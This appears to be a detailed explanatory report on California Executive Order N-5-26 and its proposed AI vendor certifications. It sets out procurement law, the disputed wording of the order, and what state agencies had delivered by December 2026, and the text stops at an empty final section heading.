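# California's AI vendor certification under Executive Order N-5-26

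## How California buys AI and why the order was issued

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26*, on how California's state government buys and uses artificial intelligence, on 30 March 2026. Its first paragraph gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. In these certifications, companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against misuse of their technology. The misuses listed are illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery), models that display harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and civil liberties.

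Most of the order concerns generative AI (GenAI), systems that produce text, images, code or other content. The order instructs the Governor's own departments, as any California executive order does, and puts no direct duty on companies. Newsom asked for recommendations for a certification but did not create one, so what a vendor will have to sign depends on what the departments later adopt and how they make purchases.

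### Who buys what

The California Government Operations Agency (GovOps), one of 11 cabinet-level bodies that report to the Governor, is responsible for 16 departments and offices, two of which run state purchasing. The Department of General Services (DGS), which GovOps calls the state's "business manager" in *Our Departments, Boards and Programs*, sets the general purchasing rules and publishes them in the State Contracting Manual. The Department of Technology (CDT) sets state IT policy and oversees technology purchases.

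The law divides technology buying between CDT and DGS. Under *Public Contract Code § 12100* (Counsel Stack), CDT has the final word on purchasing policy for all information technology and makes or supervises purchases for formal IT projects. DGS supervises the remaining technology purchases and sets the procedures for them. A department that builds a new benefits system will therefore usually deal with CDT, while one that wants licences for a writing assistant follows DGS procedures. An AI certification involves both policy (whether to require one) and procedure (which form a bidder signs, and at what step), which is presumably why Newsom gave the task to both departments.

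Neither DGS nor CDT handles every purchase itself. DGS delegates buying authority to departments that can show they follow the rules, and it consults CDT before granting that authority to a new department or moving one up a tier, according to the California Department of General Services' *Responsibilities and Authority* (2018). The Department of Finance separately reviews the funding of IT projects. In the prison system, for example, staff buy technology themselves up to a delegated limit and send anything larger to DGS or CDT, according to the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual* (2026). DGS has since given departments more buying authority by raising the spending thresholds and cutting the tiers from four to three, according to Industry Insider's *DGS Increases Departments' IT Purchasing Authority*. Any new certification would therefore have to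 be usable by ordinary purchasing officers, many of whom know little about AI.

In a competitive purchase, the department generally decides what it needs, obtains its approvals, and then issues a solicitation, such as an invitation for bids or a request for proposals. Companies submit their offers with the mandatory forms. The department checks that each offer is complete and that the bidder is fit to hold a public contract, compares the offers by the method it announced, and makes the award. For technology, the Legislature's stated aim is to meet the state's needs in the "most value-effective manner", which allows departments to weigh quality as well as price.

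California generally requires competitive bidding for larger contracts. The California Department of Technology still lists a 2002 executive order, D-55-02, which barred contracts above $100,000 without competitive bidding. However, a department can justify a non-competitive bid or order from a leveraged procurement agreement, a contract whose terms the Department of General Services (DGS) has already negotiated for all buyers. All of these routes involve forms, including certifications.

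### What a certification is

In California purchasing, a certification is a signed statement that a bidder makes as part of the contracting process. The word can mislead. Elsewhere it often means a seal that an outside body grants after an inspection, but here the company vouches for itself. What it signs is an attestation: its own formal assertion that something is true, with no outside check. (California is building a system of outside assessors too, but separately. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom told GovOps to publish the criteria for them by May 2027.)

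Bidders already sign a certification similar in subject to the one Newsom wants. California Public Law's *Public Contract Code section 2010* requires anyone who bids for or renews a state contract of $100,000 or more to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they comply with the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars businesses from discriminating against customers, and the Fair Employment and Housing Act. A company with a policy against a foreign nation or people, such as a boycott, must also certify that it does not use the policy to discriminate in violation of either act.

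The form for this, the California Department of General Services' *California Civil Rights Laws Attachment* (2017), has two statements followed by blanks for a signature, the signer's name and title, the place and date, and the firm's name and federal tax number. It has no space for an explanation or evidence. DGS applies the requirement to every purchasing method, including non-competitive bids, and suppliers must sign again whenever an amendment adds time or money to the contract. The State Contracting Manual section that gives these instructions, *California Civil Rights Laws Certification for PCC 2010*, lists only the foreign-nation item. The statute and the form also include general compliance with the two acts, so a bidder should go by the statute and the form.

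A certification on AI safeguards would require more than a signature, because Newsom wants companies to "attest to and explain" their policies. The explanation would also matter more than it would on the existing form. Courts have spent decades working out what compliance with the Unruh Act means, but the order does not define "harmful bias", so two honest vendors could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

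Self-certification still has some force because making a false statement to the state is legally risky. Procurement lawyers Michael Rizzo and Mary Buxton argue in Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* that vendors who misdescribe their AI policies could face fraud claims or actions under the California False Claims Act, a law against cheating the state out of money.

### From the 2023 order to the 2025 order

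Newsom's first order on AI, the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), dates from 6 September 2023 and was largely preparatory. He asked for a report on the uses and risks of GenAI within 60 days, an inventory of high-risk uses in every department under his authority, test environments by March 2024, and training for state workers. He also set deadlines of January 2024 for general purchasing guidelines and January 2025 for revised approval, procurement and contract terms. The guidelines had to cover safety, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and telling people when GenAI had produced the material they were given. Well before 2026, therefore, departments were expected to watch for bias in the tools they bought.

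The guidelines came out in March 2024, about two months late. In them the State of California (2024) drew a distinction that purchasing officers needed, between intentional and incidental purchases. A department makes an intentional purchase when it sets out to buy a GenAI product. The purchase is incidental when GenAI turns up inside something else, as when a department hires a firm to run a public awareness campaign and the firm proposes to make the posters with an image generator. Both kinds brought new steps:

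- Every solicitation, whatever its value, had to tell bidders to disclose any GenAI in their offer.
- Departments could buy GenAI only through a written solicitation, which ruled out some quick methods for small purchases.
- The department's chief information officer had to evaluate the risk and consult CDT.
- The contract had to include special GenAI terms, and an amendment that added new GenAI, changed its risk level or modified the underlying technology had to go back to CDT before anyone signed it.

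The agencies called the guidelines interim, but parts of them took effect immediately. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) required the disclosure notice from 21 March 2024 and full compliance by 30 April. DGS told buyers in *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2024) that the new rules covered new solicitations for all types of goods and services, and it added the rules to the State Contracting Manual.

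Vendors had a fairly small part in this process. A bidder had to disclose its GenAI and fill in a fact sheet about it, and the department then judged the risk of its own planned use. A company that sold California a harmless summarising tool did not have to account for what other customers might do with the same model. The certifications Newsom asked for in 2026 could close that gap, because they concern a company's policies against misuse of its technology in general.

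Between those two steps, on 15 July 2025, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-30-25* (2025), which aimed instead to make government work faster. He told CDT to find ways to simplify the approval and purchase of technology, develop shared contracts, and set up a marketplace for business tools, including AI tools. DGS had to look for ways to ease the administrative burden on agencies and potential vendors. GovOps had one month to report back. In *Governor Newsom advances government effectiveness and efficiency with new executive order* (2025), his press office cited a quicker purchasing method as a model. Under this method, a department invites ideas for solving a problem instead of specifying a product. The state had already used it for three GenAI contracts, on highway congestion, traffic safety and customer service.

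N-30-25 sped up procurement but required no new safeguards from vendors. Eight months later, Newsom asked the same two departments to consider having vendors write another statement. The two instructions are compatible but in tension, because a certification that takes a small company weeks to prepare would undo some of the speed N-30-25 was meant to add.

California already had compulsory rules for buying GenAI from March 2024, and the certification paragraph of the 2026 order is a request for a study. Rizzo and Buxton's description of the order as a "shift from study to execution" therefore seems only half right.

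### A purchasing condition compared with a law

California also regulates some AI companies directly, mainly through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which build the most advanced models and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, have annual gross revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and transparency reports about their models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's Senate floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

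A developer that meets the definition in SB 53 has these duties whether or not it sells to the state, and the Attorney General can enforce them, as the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) notes. A purchasing condition applies only to companies that choose to bid. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to bid, which loses it the state's business but leaves it free to sell to everyone else in California. If it signs, it takes on the added risk of liability for a false statement.

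A purchasing condition reaches further than SB 53 in other ways. A ten-person firm that resells a chatbot to a state department is far too small to be a large frontier developer under SB 53, but it could well have to sign a certification. The Legislature wrote SB 53 with catastrophic harms in mind, while the certifications would deal with abusive images, discrimination and surveillance. A governor can also start the process without a vote in the Legislature, though he cannot finish it on any terms he likes. Newsom limited the certifications to what is "consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations", and he closed the order with the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

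### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom gave his official reasons in the order's recitals, its opening "whereas" paragraphs. He wrote that GenAI could make government more efficient, help detect fraud and support scientific research, but that without safeguards it could also bring mass surveillance, manipulation of information and civil rights violations. Surveillance was a new concern that he had not listed in the recitals of Executive Order N-12-23, which named bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, deception and discrimination.

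In the recitals, Newsom also argues for acting through contracts, calling public procurement one of the strongest tools governments have to "shape market behavior and encourage responsible innovation". The idea is that AI companies tend to sell much the same product to all their customers, so a safeguard that one very large customer insists on may protect the rest. Rizzo and Buxton accept this and expect California's terms to influence company policies nationally or even globally.

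They may be right, but the order contains little evidence for it. Newsom notes in the recitals that 33 of the top 50 AI companies are based in California, but that doesn't show that the state is an important customer. Neither the order nor the press release includes a figure for what California spends on AI. Much also depends on what the certification will require. If a company can satisfy it by describing policies it already has, the state will learn something about the company, but the market won't change.

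The recitals do not mention President Trump or the federal government. However, in its press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, the California Governor's Office accused the Trump administration of "contracting missteps" and of trying to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights. Newsom spoke of people in Washington "creating contracts in the shadow of misuse". These are political claims, and the release names no contract or company to support them. Newsom and his staff were probably referring to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk earlier that month. Trump blamed Anthropic, saying it was trying to "strong-arm" the government and dictate its military policy, as The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*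 (2026) reported.

StateScoop, a news site on state technology, described the order as an attempt to counter the administration's "more hands-off approach" to AI regulation. That criticism, that Washington asks too little of AI companies as a regulator, differs from the one in the press release from Newsom's office, which objects to what Washington asks of them as a customer. Both disputes were active in March 2026, when the White House also called on Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

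Official descriptions of the order have tended to go beyond its text. The order, which Newsom signed in March, asks DGS and CDT to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. Rizzo and Buxton wrote in May that it did not yet impose any binding legal requirement on companies. The press release first describes an order "to explore stronger AI standards", but later describes GovOps as developing a plan for contracting processes that vet companies. CDT's list of executive orders describes the two departments as developing "new AI procurement standards". By September 2026, Newsom was describing N-5-26, in the recitals of Executive Order N-9-26, as an instruction to ensure that AI procurement protects civil rights.

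## What the order requires, clause by clause

The certification scheme is based on paragraph 1 of the order, which is one long sentence with many qualifying phrases. Most of the disagreement about the order comes from readers who left out one or two of those phrases.

### The wording of paragraph 1

The only firm duty in this sentence of Paragraph 1 is that DGS and CDT "shall submit recommendations to the Governor". They could satisfy it by sending him a memo, without first consulting vendors or drafting a form that a purchasing officer could use. Elsewhere, the order requires GovOps to "publish" a toolkit on collecting less personal data and CDT to "issue" guidance on watermarks. Executive Order N-9-26 uses the words "publicly post them" for the outside assessors' criteria. Paragraph 1 does not require the recommendations to be published, so vendors have no guarantee of seeing them.

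The recommendations are for certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes". By using "may", Newsom left open whether the state would use the certifications at all. In the California Department of General Services' *State Contracting Manual* (2026), "must" and "shall" mark requirements, while "may" gives a department full discretion, with no consequence for doing otherwise. Those definitions were written for the manual, not for the Governor's orders, but "may" has a similar meaning in ordinary English. By writing "processes" rather than "contracts", Newsom also left open whether the certifications would be used in the bid package, in the vetting of suppliers for a shared contract, or in the contract itself.

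The next phrase, "where consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations", sets a limit. *Public Contract Code section 12102*, for example, generally requires departments to buy technology through competition, unless the Director of General Services finds that only one product meets the need or that there is an emergency. A certification so demanding that only one or two suppliers could sign it would be hard to reconcile with that rule. DGS and CDT would probably also need legislation to impose special penalties for false statements. The Darfur Contracting Act, which restricts contracts with companies doing certain business in Sudan, sets such penalties in the statute itself.

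The oddest phrase is "allowing entities seeking to do business with the state" to attest, since Newsom could have written "requiring". Read literally, "allowing" means the statement is optional, though perhaps it earns a bidder some credit. The word could also describe a compulsory form with room for an explanation.

Companies would "attest to and explain" their "policies and safeguards", so they would describe what they do about misuse without having to show how well it works. Newsom did not ask for test results or an outside inspection. He left the departments to decide how long an explanation should be, whether the state would score it, and whether the public could read it.

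Two other phrases make the list of subjects flexible. "As applicable" allows a subject to be omitted if it has no bearing on the product. For example, a company that sells transcription software may have little to explain about intimate images. It is unclear from the text whether the vendor or the buyer decides what applies. "Including but not limited to" lets DGS and CDT add subjects. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) says the certifications "must address" all three named areas. That fairly describes what the departments had to consider, but it is too strong a prediction of what every vendor would have to answer.

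### The three subjects

Paragraph 1 names these kinds of misuse:

- "exploitation or distribution of illegal content", with two examples: child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes AI-generated images as well as real ones;
- use of models that "display harmful bias or lack governance to reduce the risk" of it;
- violation of civil rights and civil liberties, with free speech, voting, human autonomy, and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance as examples.

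Violent content is not one of the three listed items, and the text gives vendors no basis for treating it as a fourth unless DGS and CDT add it. They could do so, since the list is open and the sentence also mentions protecting "public safety". Illegal violent material would fall under the first item, but lawful gore would not.

The bias item has two halves joined by "or", so a company whose model performs well in tests would still have to account for having nobody responsible for checking it. The item also concerns the *use* of models, so it applies to a firm that builds a product on someone else's model as well as to the model's developer.

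The California Governor's Office reworded this item in its press release as models that "display bias or lack technology to prevent such bias", dropping the word "harmful" and replacing governance with technology. A vendor with a review committee, a complaints process and regular audits has governance, whether or not it has installed a filter. The order is therefore a better basis for a vendor's statement than the press release.

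In the civil rights item, "unlawful" seems to apply to detention and surveillance as well as discrimination. If so, a company that sells cameras for lawful police use would have to account only for its safeguards against illegal use, not for the surveillance itself. Newsom did not define "human autonomy". A vendor could take it to mean protection from manipulative chatbots, a person's right to have a human make an important decision, or both.

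### Where readers disagree

Early news reports mostly dropped the qualifiers. *California AI order requires firms seeking state contracts to have safeguards* (Méndez, Reuters, 2026) said the order "requires" those firms to provide safeguards against misuse. CBS News' *California imposes new AI regulations on businesses* made the order sound like a law for the whole industry.

*California to bar AI vendors that can't prove bias safeguards* (Computerworld, 2026) overstated the requirement most, reporting that vendors "must prove" they have safeguards or risk being barred from state contracts. *Newsom Orders Stricter AI Safeguards for California State Contracts* (Ticong, 2026) was right in substance when it reported on the day of signing that vendors "may be asked to attest", since an attestation is much weaker than proof. Computerworld's claim about exclusion may come from paragraph 3, where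 Newsom asked for ideas on keeping state contracts from companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Weak bias safeguards alone would not meet that test.

DLA Piper's *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026) found that the order places no immediately binding obligations on private companies. Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest in its ambition", and Alston & Bird described it as "not self-executing", meaning that nothing changes for companies until state agencies act.

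The firms disagree about whether vendors will eventually have to sign. Wiley, in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026), told clients that the state "must develop" certifications that "require" companies to attest. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) said Newsom directed agencies to incorporate safeguards into contracting, which treats the order's "may be incorporated" as a decision already made. Pillsbury's Rizzo and Buxton wrote that companies "will need to attest", but advised them to watch whether the Governor adopts the recommendations. Baker Botts' *California publishes executive order on AI* used "may be required", but expected the agencies' actions to bind companies "operating GenAI within the state", a far larger group than those that sell to the state.

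If the state adopts any certification, a compulsory one still seems most likely. The Governor's Office spoke of processes that vet companies "based in part on" how they attest and explain, and vetting achieves little if the companies with the weakest safeguards can decline to answer. The certifications already in California's contracting rules, on civil rights and on business in Sudan and Iran, are also compulsory for the contracts they cover. But this is a guess about policy, since the word "allowing" would equally permit a voluntary statement or one that earns points when bids are compared.

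#### Companies that do not sell AI

Paragraph 1 does not contain "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "GenAI". It refers to "entities", "their technologies" and, in the bias item, "models". Under that wording, DGS and CDT could recommend a certification for a payroll company or a maker of security cameras. The wording supports Wiley's warning that the directive "is not limited only to AI vendors" better than it supports Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26: AI Certification Standards* (2026), which assumes that it is and refers throughout to certifications for "AI vendors".

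Akin's reading fits the order's purpose better, since nearly all of the recitals are about AI or technology. A sensible drafter would probably use "as applicable" so that vendors such as cleaning contractors would not have to explain their policies on language models. The harder cases are vendors that use AI to provide other services, such as a consultancy that writes its reports with a chatbot or an insurer that flags suspicious claims with a statistical model. If the insurer's model produces no text or images, it would not count as GenAI, but it could easily meet California's broader legal definition of AI, quoted by Akin, which includes systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Ropes & Gray listed the treatment of systems beyond GenAI among the questions the recommendations would have to answer.

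#### Who drafts the certifications

Newsom assigned the drafting of the certification recommendations to the Department of General Services (DGS) and the California Department of Technology (CDT). The Governor's Office, however, wrote that the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) would develop the plan, and Wiley also put GovOps in charge, "in coordination with" the two departments. The confusion is understandable because both departments belong to GovOps, and paragraph 3 gives GovOps the lead on a related task. The distinction makes little difference to what a vendor signs, but anyone who wants to comment on the certifications or request a copy of the recommendations should start with DGS and CDT.

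### What was due on 28 July 2026

The 120 days ran from 30 March, the day Newsom signed the order, to 28 July 2026, the date Baker Botts also gives.

The 28 July deadline was for advice. Newsom set no date for his own decision, the finished form or the first contract to include it. Cat Casey, a legal technology adviser, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) that on 28 July the standards would "start gating access" to the world's fourth-largest economy. Even a certification in full force would control access only to state contracts, a small part of that economy. Casey also argued that companies could not lobby a certification requirement before it took effect. Ropes & Gray more soundly advised that the 120 days were a critical period for companies to engage with the process, because the departments had not yet settled anything.

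### From a recommendation to a contract term

Before a recommended certification can bind a vendor, several people have to make decisions:

1. DGS and CDT choose what to recommend and send it to the Governor.
2. The Governor decides whether and how to use it, as Ropes & Gray read the process.
3. If the proposal conflicts with a statute, the Legislature has to change the statute or the departments have to change the proposal.
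4. DGS and CDT write the requirement into purchasing policy. For technology, section 12102 makes DGS keep all the policies in the State Administrative Manual, including those that CDT sets for IT projects.
5. DGS adds the wording to the state's standard documents. In contracts for services other than IT, departments incorporate a set of general terms, and these bring in certification clauses that the contractor signs separately. Departments may not revise DGS's standard forms without its approval.
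6. A department puts the certification in a solicitation, the winning bidder signs it, and authorised people on both sides sign the contract. DGS's lawyers must also approve most non-IT service contracts above $50,000, or from $150,000 where DGS has given the department a higher limit.

The policy need not take long to write. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to give public notice and take comments before adopting a regulation, but Government Code section 14615.1 exempts DGS's purchasing policies from that act, and section 11543 exempts CDT's from its rulemaking provisions. The departments may still ask for comments, but vendors cannot count on a formal chance to object. Baker Botts' description of the 120 days as a "rulemaking and recommendation process" is therefore misleading.

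DGS and CDT have already turned one executive order into contract language. In its manual, DGS lists the provisions that state contracts generally need and the legal source for each, usually a statute. For the GenAI provision, which all contracts must include unless specifically exempt, DGS cites Executive Order N-12-23 and the documents that it and CDT used to carry out the order. The departments could handle an AI certification the same way, without a new law, as long as it is consistent with existing law.

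### Legal force

The National Law Review's *What Authority Exactly Does The Governor Have Under The Emergency Services Act?* states that the executive branch cannot make law through regulations unless the Legislature has given it that power. This principle keeps an order like N-5-26 from being a law for companies. The Legislature has granted the power for emergencies in *Government Code section 8567*, which gives a governor's orders carrying out the Emergency Services Act "the force and effect of law". Newsom did not invoke that act in N-5-26 but relied in general terms on the state constitution and statutes. Akin concludes that the order lacks the force of law.

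DGS acknowledges at the start of its manual that the manual does not override requirements from superseding executive orders, so a state purchasing officer could not ignore a certification that the Governor had ordered into use just because the manual hadn't been updated.

Under its closing clause, Newsom's order creates no rights or benefits "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, its agencies, its employees "or any other person". An advocacy group therefore could not use the order to sue DGS for missing the July deadline, and a company could not use it to demand a certification that would help it win work. Because the clause covers "any other person", nobody could use the order to sue a vendor over poor safeguards either. Ordinary contract and false claims law would, however, apply to a signed certification.

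### Existing contracts, outside vendors and local governments

Paragraph 1 concerns companies "seeking to do business" with the state, and Akin reads it as forward-looking, with no instruction to re-examine existing contracts. Newsom gave no instruction on renewals or amendments, so a vendor whose contract has several years left could still have to certify before it ends. DGS could apply the rule it uses for the existing civil rights form, which suppliers must sign again when an amendment adds time or money.

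Akin advised that the order applies to vendors nationwide, and nothing in the text would exempt a foreign supplier. A reseller in Texas that bids for a California state contract faces the same requirements as a developer in San Francisco.

The order applies only to state bodies and their "state contracting processes", so cities, counties and school districts can keep buying AI under their own rules. They might still benefit somewhat from a certification if they buy through a state-negotiated agreement, because the supplier would already have signed it. DGS treats the University of California and California State University as exempt from the main body of state service-contracting law and has separate model terms for state agreements with them. A new clause in DGS's standard terms would therefore probably not apply to the universities' own purchases.

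### The order's other directives

The rest of the order requires more finished products than paragraph 1 does. Everything except the review of federal designations had the same 120-day deadline.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CDT's State Chief Information Security Officer, then DGS and CDT | Review new federal supply chain risk designations (findings that a company's products endanger government systems); if one is improper, issue guidance so that departments can still buy from the company | None |
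| 3 | GovOps, consulting DGS and CDT | Recommend any reforms needed to contractor responsibility, the test of whether a bidder is fit to hold a public contract | 28 July 2026 |
| 4(a) | GovOps, including CDT, DGS, the Office of Data and Innovation and the Department of Human Resources | Help state employees get vetted GenAI tools for general use | 28 July 2026 |
| 4(b) | Same bodies | Share good practice on buying and using AI through two existing state groups | 28 July 2026 |
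| 4(c) | Same bodies | Update the State Digital Strategy to identify uses for GenAI | 28 July 2026 |
| 4(d) | Same bodies | Develop a pilot app or website that organises public services by life event, such as finding a job | 28 July 2026 |
| 4(e) | Same bodies | Expand training on AI and other new technology | 28 July 2026 |
| 4(f) | Same bodies | Publish a toolkit to help departments collect less personal data, and help selected departments use it | 28 July 2026 |
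| 5 | CDT, with GovOps | Issue guidance to departments on watermarking images and video that AI has generated or significantly altered | 28 July 2026 |

Paragraph 2 sets no deadline, which DLA Piper reads as a sign that the duty is continuing. That reading makes sense, because state officials can't know when the federal government will next designate a company.

Paragraph 4(f) may affect vendors before any certification does. Newsom specified that the data toolkit should contain "special contract provisions", and Baker Botts expects these to lead to stricter contract terms on how much data a vendor may collect, how long it may keep it and how it may use it.

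## What the agencies had produced by December 2026

By 5 December 2026, more than four months after the deadline, no text of the recommendations for AI certifications was public. California's purchasing rules also showed no sign of a new certification, so a company bidding for state work that month apparently had nothing extra to sign under paragraph 1. The state had produced more under other parts of the order, including a toolkit on collecting less personal data and a prototype AI assistant for the public.

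### The certification recommendations

Newsom provided some of the best evidence that no certification had taken effect by the autumn. On 18 September, seven weeks after the deadline, he reviewed his earlier AI orders in the recitals of Executive Order N-9-26. He listed results of the 2023 order, such as purchasing guidelines, training and pilot projects, but for N-5-26 he described only what he had told his administration to do. He would probably have mentioned a finished certification there if he had one.

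The California Department of Technology (CDT) does not seem to have announced one either. On 16 November, the three latest news items on its home page were dated 31 July, 20 October and 6 November, and none had a headline about certifications. This is weaker evidence, because CDT usually announces policy in numbered letters to departments rather than as news items.

CDT and DGS may have met the deadline, since they had to give the recommendations only to Newsom and could have done so privately.

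Reports to the Legislature are easier to trace. When GovOps sent lawmakers a report on its GenAI trials in May, the California State Assembly (2026) recorded its title, its date and the part of the Budget Act of 2025 that required it. California also keeps an online register of reports that agencies must send to the Legislature. One entry, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, covers a GovOps framework for CalCompute, a planned public computing resource for AI. It lists the due date, 1 January 2027, and has spaces for the filing date and a link. Neither record had to include the certification recommendations, because Newsom requested them himself.

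Newsom can still publish such advice even when his order doesn't require it. In N-9-26 he told GovOps to submit recommendations on AI safety law to his office by 16 November, again without requiring publication. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) records that he released the full report on 18 November, with the names of four outside experts who had advised on it. The comparison weakly suggests that in December he did not yet have a certification plan he wanted to announce. He may also have seen less reason to publicise one, because a form for bidders is less newsworthy than the November report's proposal for emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models.

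The November report is about laws for AI developers, including mandatory outside testing. It does not cover what a bidder for a state contract should sign, but it could easily be mistaken for the certification recommendations because both are GenAI-era recommendations from the same part of government.

Other products of the order appeared in the summer, so DGS and CDT probably sent Newsom something around that time that he had not publicly acted on. This is a guess, and the departments could instead have been late. GovOps' separate recommendations on contractor responsibility, due the same day, were not public either.

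### The claim that standards were already in force

NationGraph (2026), which tracks government purchasing, gave a very different account in an article on the 30 days to 27 August. It referred to "the certification standards CDT and DGS have set" and warned that vendors who could not meet them would be ineligible for California contracts. As evidence, it cited nine AI-related requests for proposals in California in those 30 days, up from an average of 2.8 a month over the previous year. NationGraph argued that agencies had been waiting for the new rules and started buying once they had them.

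However, NationGraph did not quote the standards or name a bulletin, form or manual section that contained them. It also wrote that Newsom had told the departments to "publish" certification requirements, when he had asked them to submit recommendations. It advised readers to watch whether CDT would publish a registry of certified vendors "on schedule", but the order does not call for a registry or set a schedule for one. NationGraph seems to have assumed that the rules existed because the deadline had passed.

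The purchases it named do not help its case, because all four came from local bodies, which the order does not cover:

- the Alameda City Housing Authority wanted advice on an AI policy;
- the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety wanted an assistant for checking permits;
- the Sanitation Districts of Los Angeles County wanted software to analyse sewer pipes;
- the San Diego Police Department wanted a tool for writing reports.

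The certification would apply only to state contracts, so a police department in San Diego had no reason to wait for it. NationGraph also cited an irrigation district in Grass Valley that was drafting an AI policy, and took this as a sign of pressure from the order. But the reasons NationGraph reported for the policy were cybersecurity, data privacy and ethical use, which would concern a utility in any state.

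The count of nine RFPs may well be accurate, but it is too small to support a strong conclusion. NationGraph itself reported 17 RFPs in July 2025, nearly twice as many as in the 2026 period and eight months before Newsom signed the order. That month fell just outside the 12 months in its chart. Including it would raise the monthly average from 2.8 to about 3.9, and the nine RFPs would be 2.3 times the average instead of 3.2. Summer may simply be a busy season, since California's budget year starts on 1 July.

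The timing also counts against NationGraph's theory. A public body usually needs weeks or months to write an RFP and get it approved, so RFPs that came out in the last days of July were almost certainly in preparation before 28 July, when the supposed standards would have appeared.

### The other directives

For the rest of the order, the agencies had some finished products and some older projects that fit its aims, but there were also gaps. The table shows the status of the directives in paragraphs 4 and 5 as of 5 December 2026.

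| Directive | What was public | Issuer and date | Did the issuer link it to the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to GenAI tools | Poppy, an in-house assistant | CDT, 1 July 2026 | No, CDT linked it to the 2023 order |
| Sharing good practice | No product found | None | Not applicable |
| Update to the State Digital Strategy | No update found | None | Not applicable |
| Pilot app organised by life event | AskCA, a prototype | Office of Data and Innovation; Newsom introduced it on 9 September 2026 | Yes |
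| More staff training | GenAI training pages | CDT, undated, online by 30 July 2026 | No link found |
| Data minimization toolkit | Online toolkit | CalData, undated, online by 28 July 2026 | Not on its main page |
| Watermarking guidance | No text found | None | Not applicable |

#### The data minimization toolkit

Data minimization means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a programme needs. The *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* comes from CalData, the state's data team in the Office of Data and Innovation, one of the bodies Newsom had made responsible for this task. The toolkit was online on the day of the deadline and closely matches what he asked for, but CalData may have started it before the order, since the main page has no date and does not mention N-5-26.

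CalData organised the toolkit by what a department needs. Staff can learn the basics, adopt good practices, find and delete data they do not need, or get instructions for answering data-sharing requests. Another part is for teams that want to make sure their vendors meet the state's privacy expectations. There, CalData tells them to "embed data minimization principles in contracts".

The toolkit is only guidance until a department writes language from it into a contract, so that step matters most to vendors. A bidder can ask the department early whether it plans to use the toolkit's language, and should keep a copy of that language because CalData updates the toolkit as needs change.

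Newsom also wanted the agencies to help selected departments that have sensitive data use the toolkit. CalData offers an email address for questions, but there is no public list of departments that have received help using it.

#### AskCA

AskCA, an AI assistant meant to give Californians a single place to ask about state and local services, has the clearest connection to the order. The Governor of California's press office presented it as "delivering on" the March order in *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA* (2026). The assistant is organised around life events, including the three Newsom gave as examples in the order: finding a job, starting a business and recovering from a disaster.

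The announcement came six weeks after the deadline, but the Office of Data and Innovation had already built the prototype and tested it with more than 100 general users, so the office may have met the deadline. The state traces the prototype to its response to the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, before the order was issued. More than 140 fire recovery leaders and survivors took part in the early research and testing.

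In September the office invited adult residents of California to volunteer as testers. The state's human resources department planned to start using AskCA's technology live on 30 September to match job seekers' skills with state vacancies. The office used Claude, a model from Anthropic, to build AskCA's store of information. Anthropic has a separate partnership with the state.

California had the AskCA assistant checked more thoroughly than paragraph 1 would require of a vendor's product. U.S. Digital Response, a group that lends technology volunteers to governments, designed tests to check whether the assistant draws on genuine government sources and answers accurately. Phillip Hunter, who leads the group's volunteers on the project, said that trust in such a tool comes from rigorous testing.

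#### Watermarking guidance

In March, the California Governor's Office promoted the planned watermarking guidance as the first of its kind in the country. No public version had appeared by December, though CDT may have sent guidance directly to departments, which the order allows.

Newsom told CDT to follow two sections of California's AI Transparency Act in its guidance. The act became operative on 2 August 2026, five days after the guidance was due. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the act applies to providers of GenAI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have a significant user base, which the act defines as more than one million monthly users or visitors.

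Under section 22757.2 of the Business and Professions Code, these providers must offer a free tool that lets people check whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or audio clip. Under section 22757.3, they must let users add a visible label to such content. They must also put a hidden label in the file, as far as technically feasible. The hidden label identifies the provider, the system and its version, and when the system created or altered the content.

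The act puts these duties on the companies that make the generators, not on state departments that use them. But a department could accidentally remove a hidden label, for example by saving an image in another format, and CDT's guidance could usefully explain how to avoid that. Newsom limited the guidance to images and video, so it might not deal with AI-generated audio, such as a voice message, which the act covers.

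Departments may already have to tell people when they use AI, whether or not they add a watermark. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires staff to add a disclosure to anything GenAI has created or substantially altered if they use it to communicate with someone about government services or benefits. A sentence at the bottom of a letter could satisfy that policy, but it would not be a watermark. A design firm that makes AI images for the state should therefore ask whether the department wants a disclosure or a watermark, and leave any hidden labels in the files.

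#### Staff tools, training and strategy

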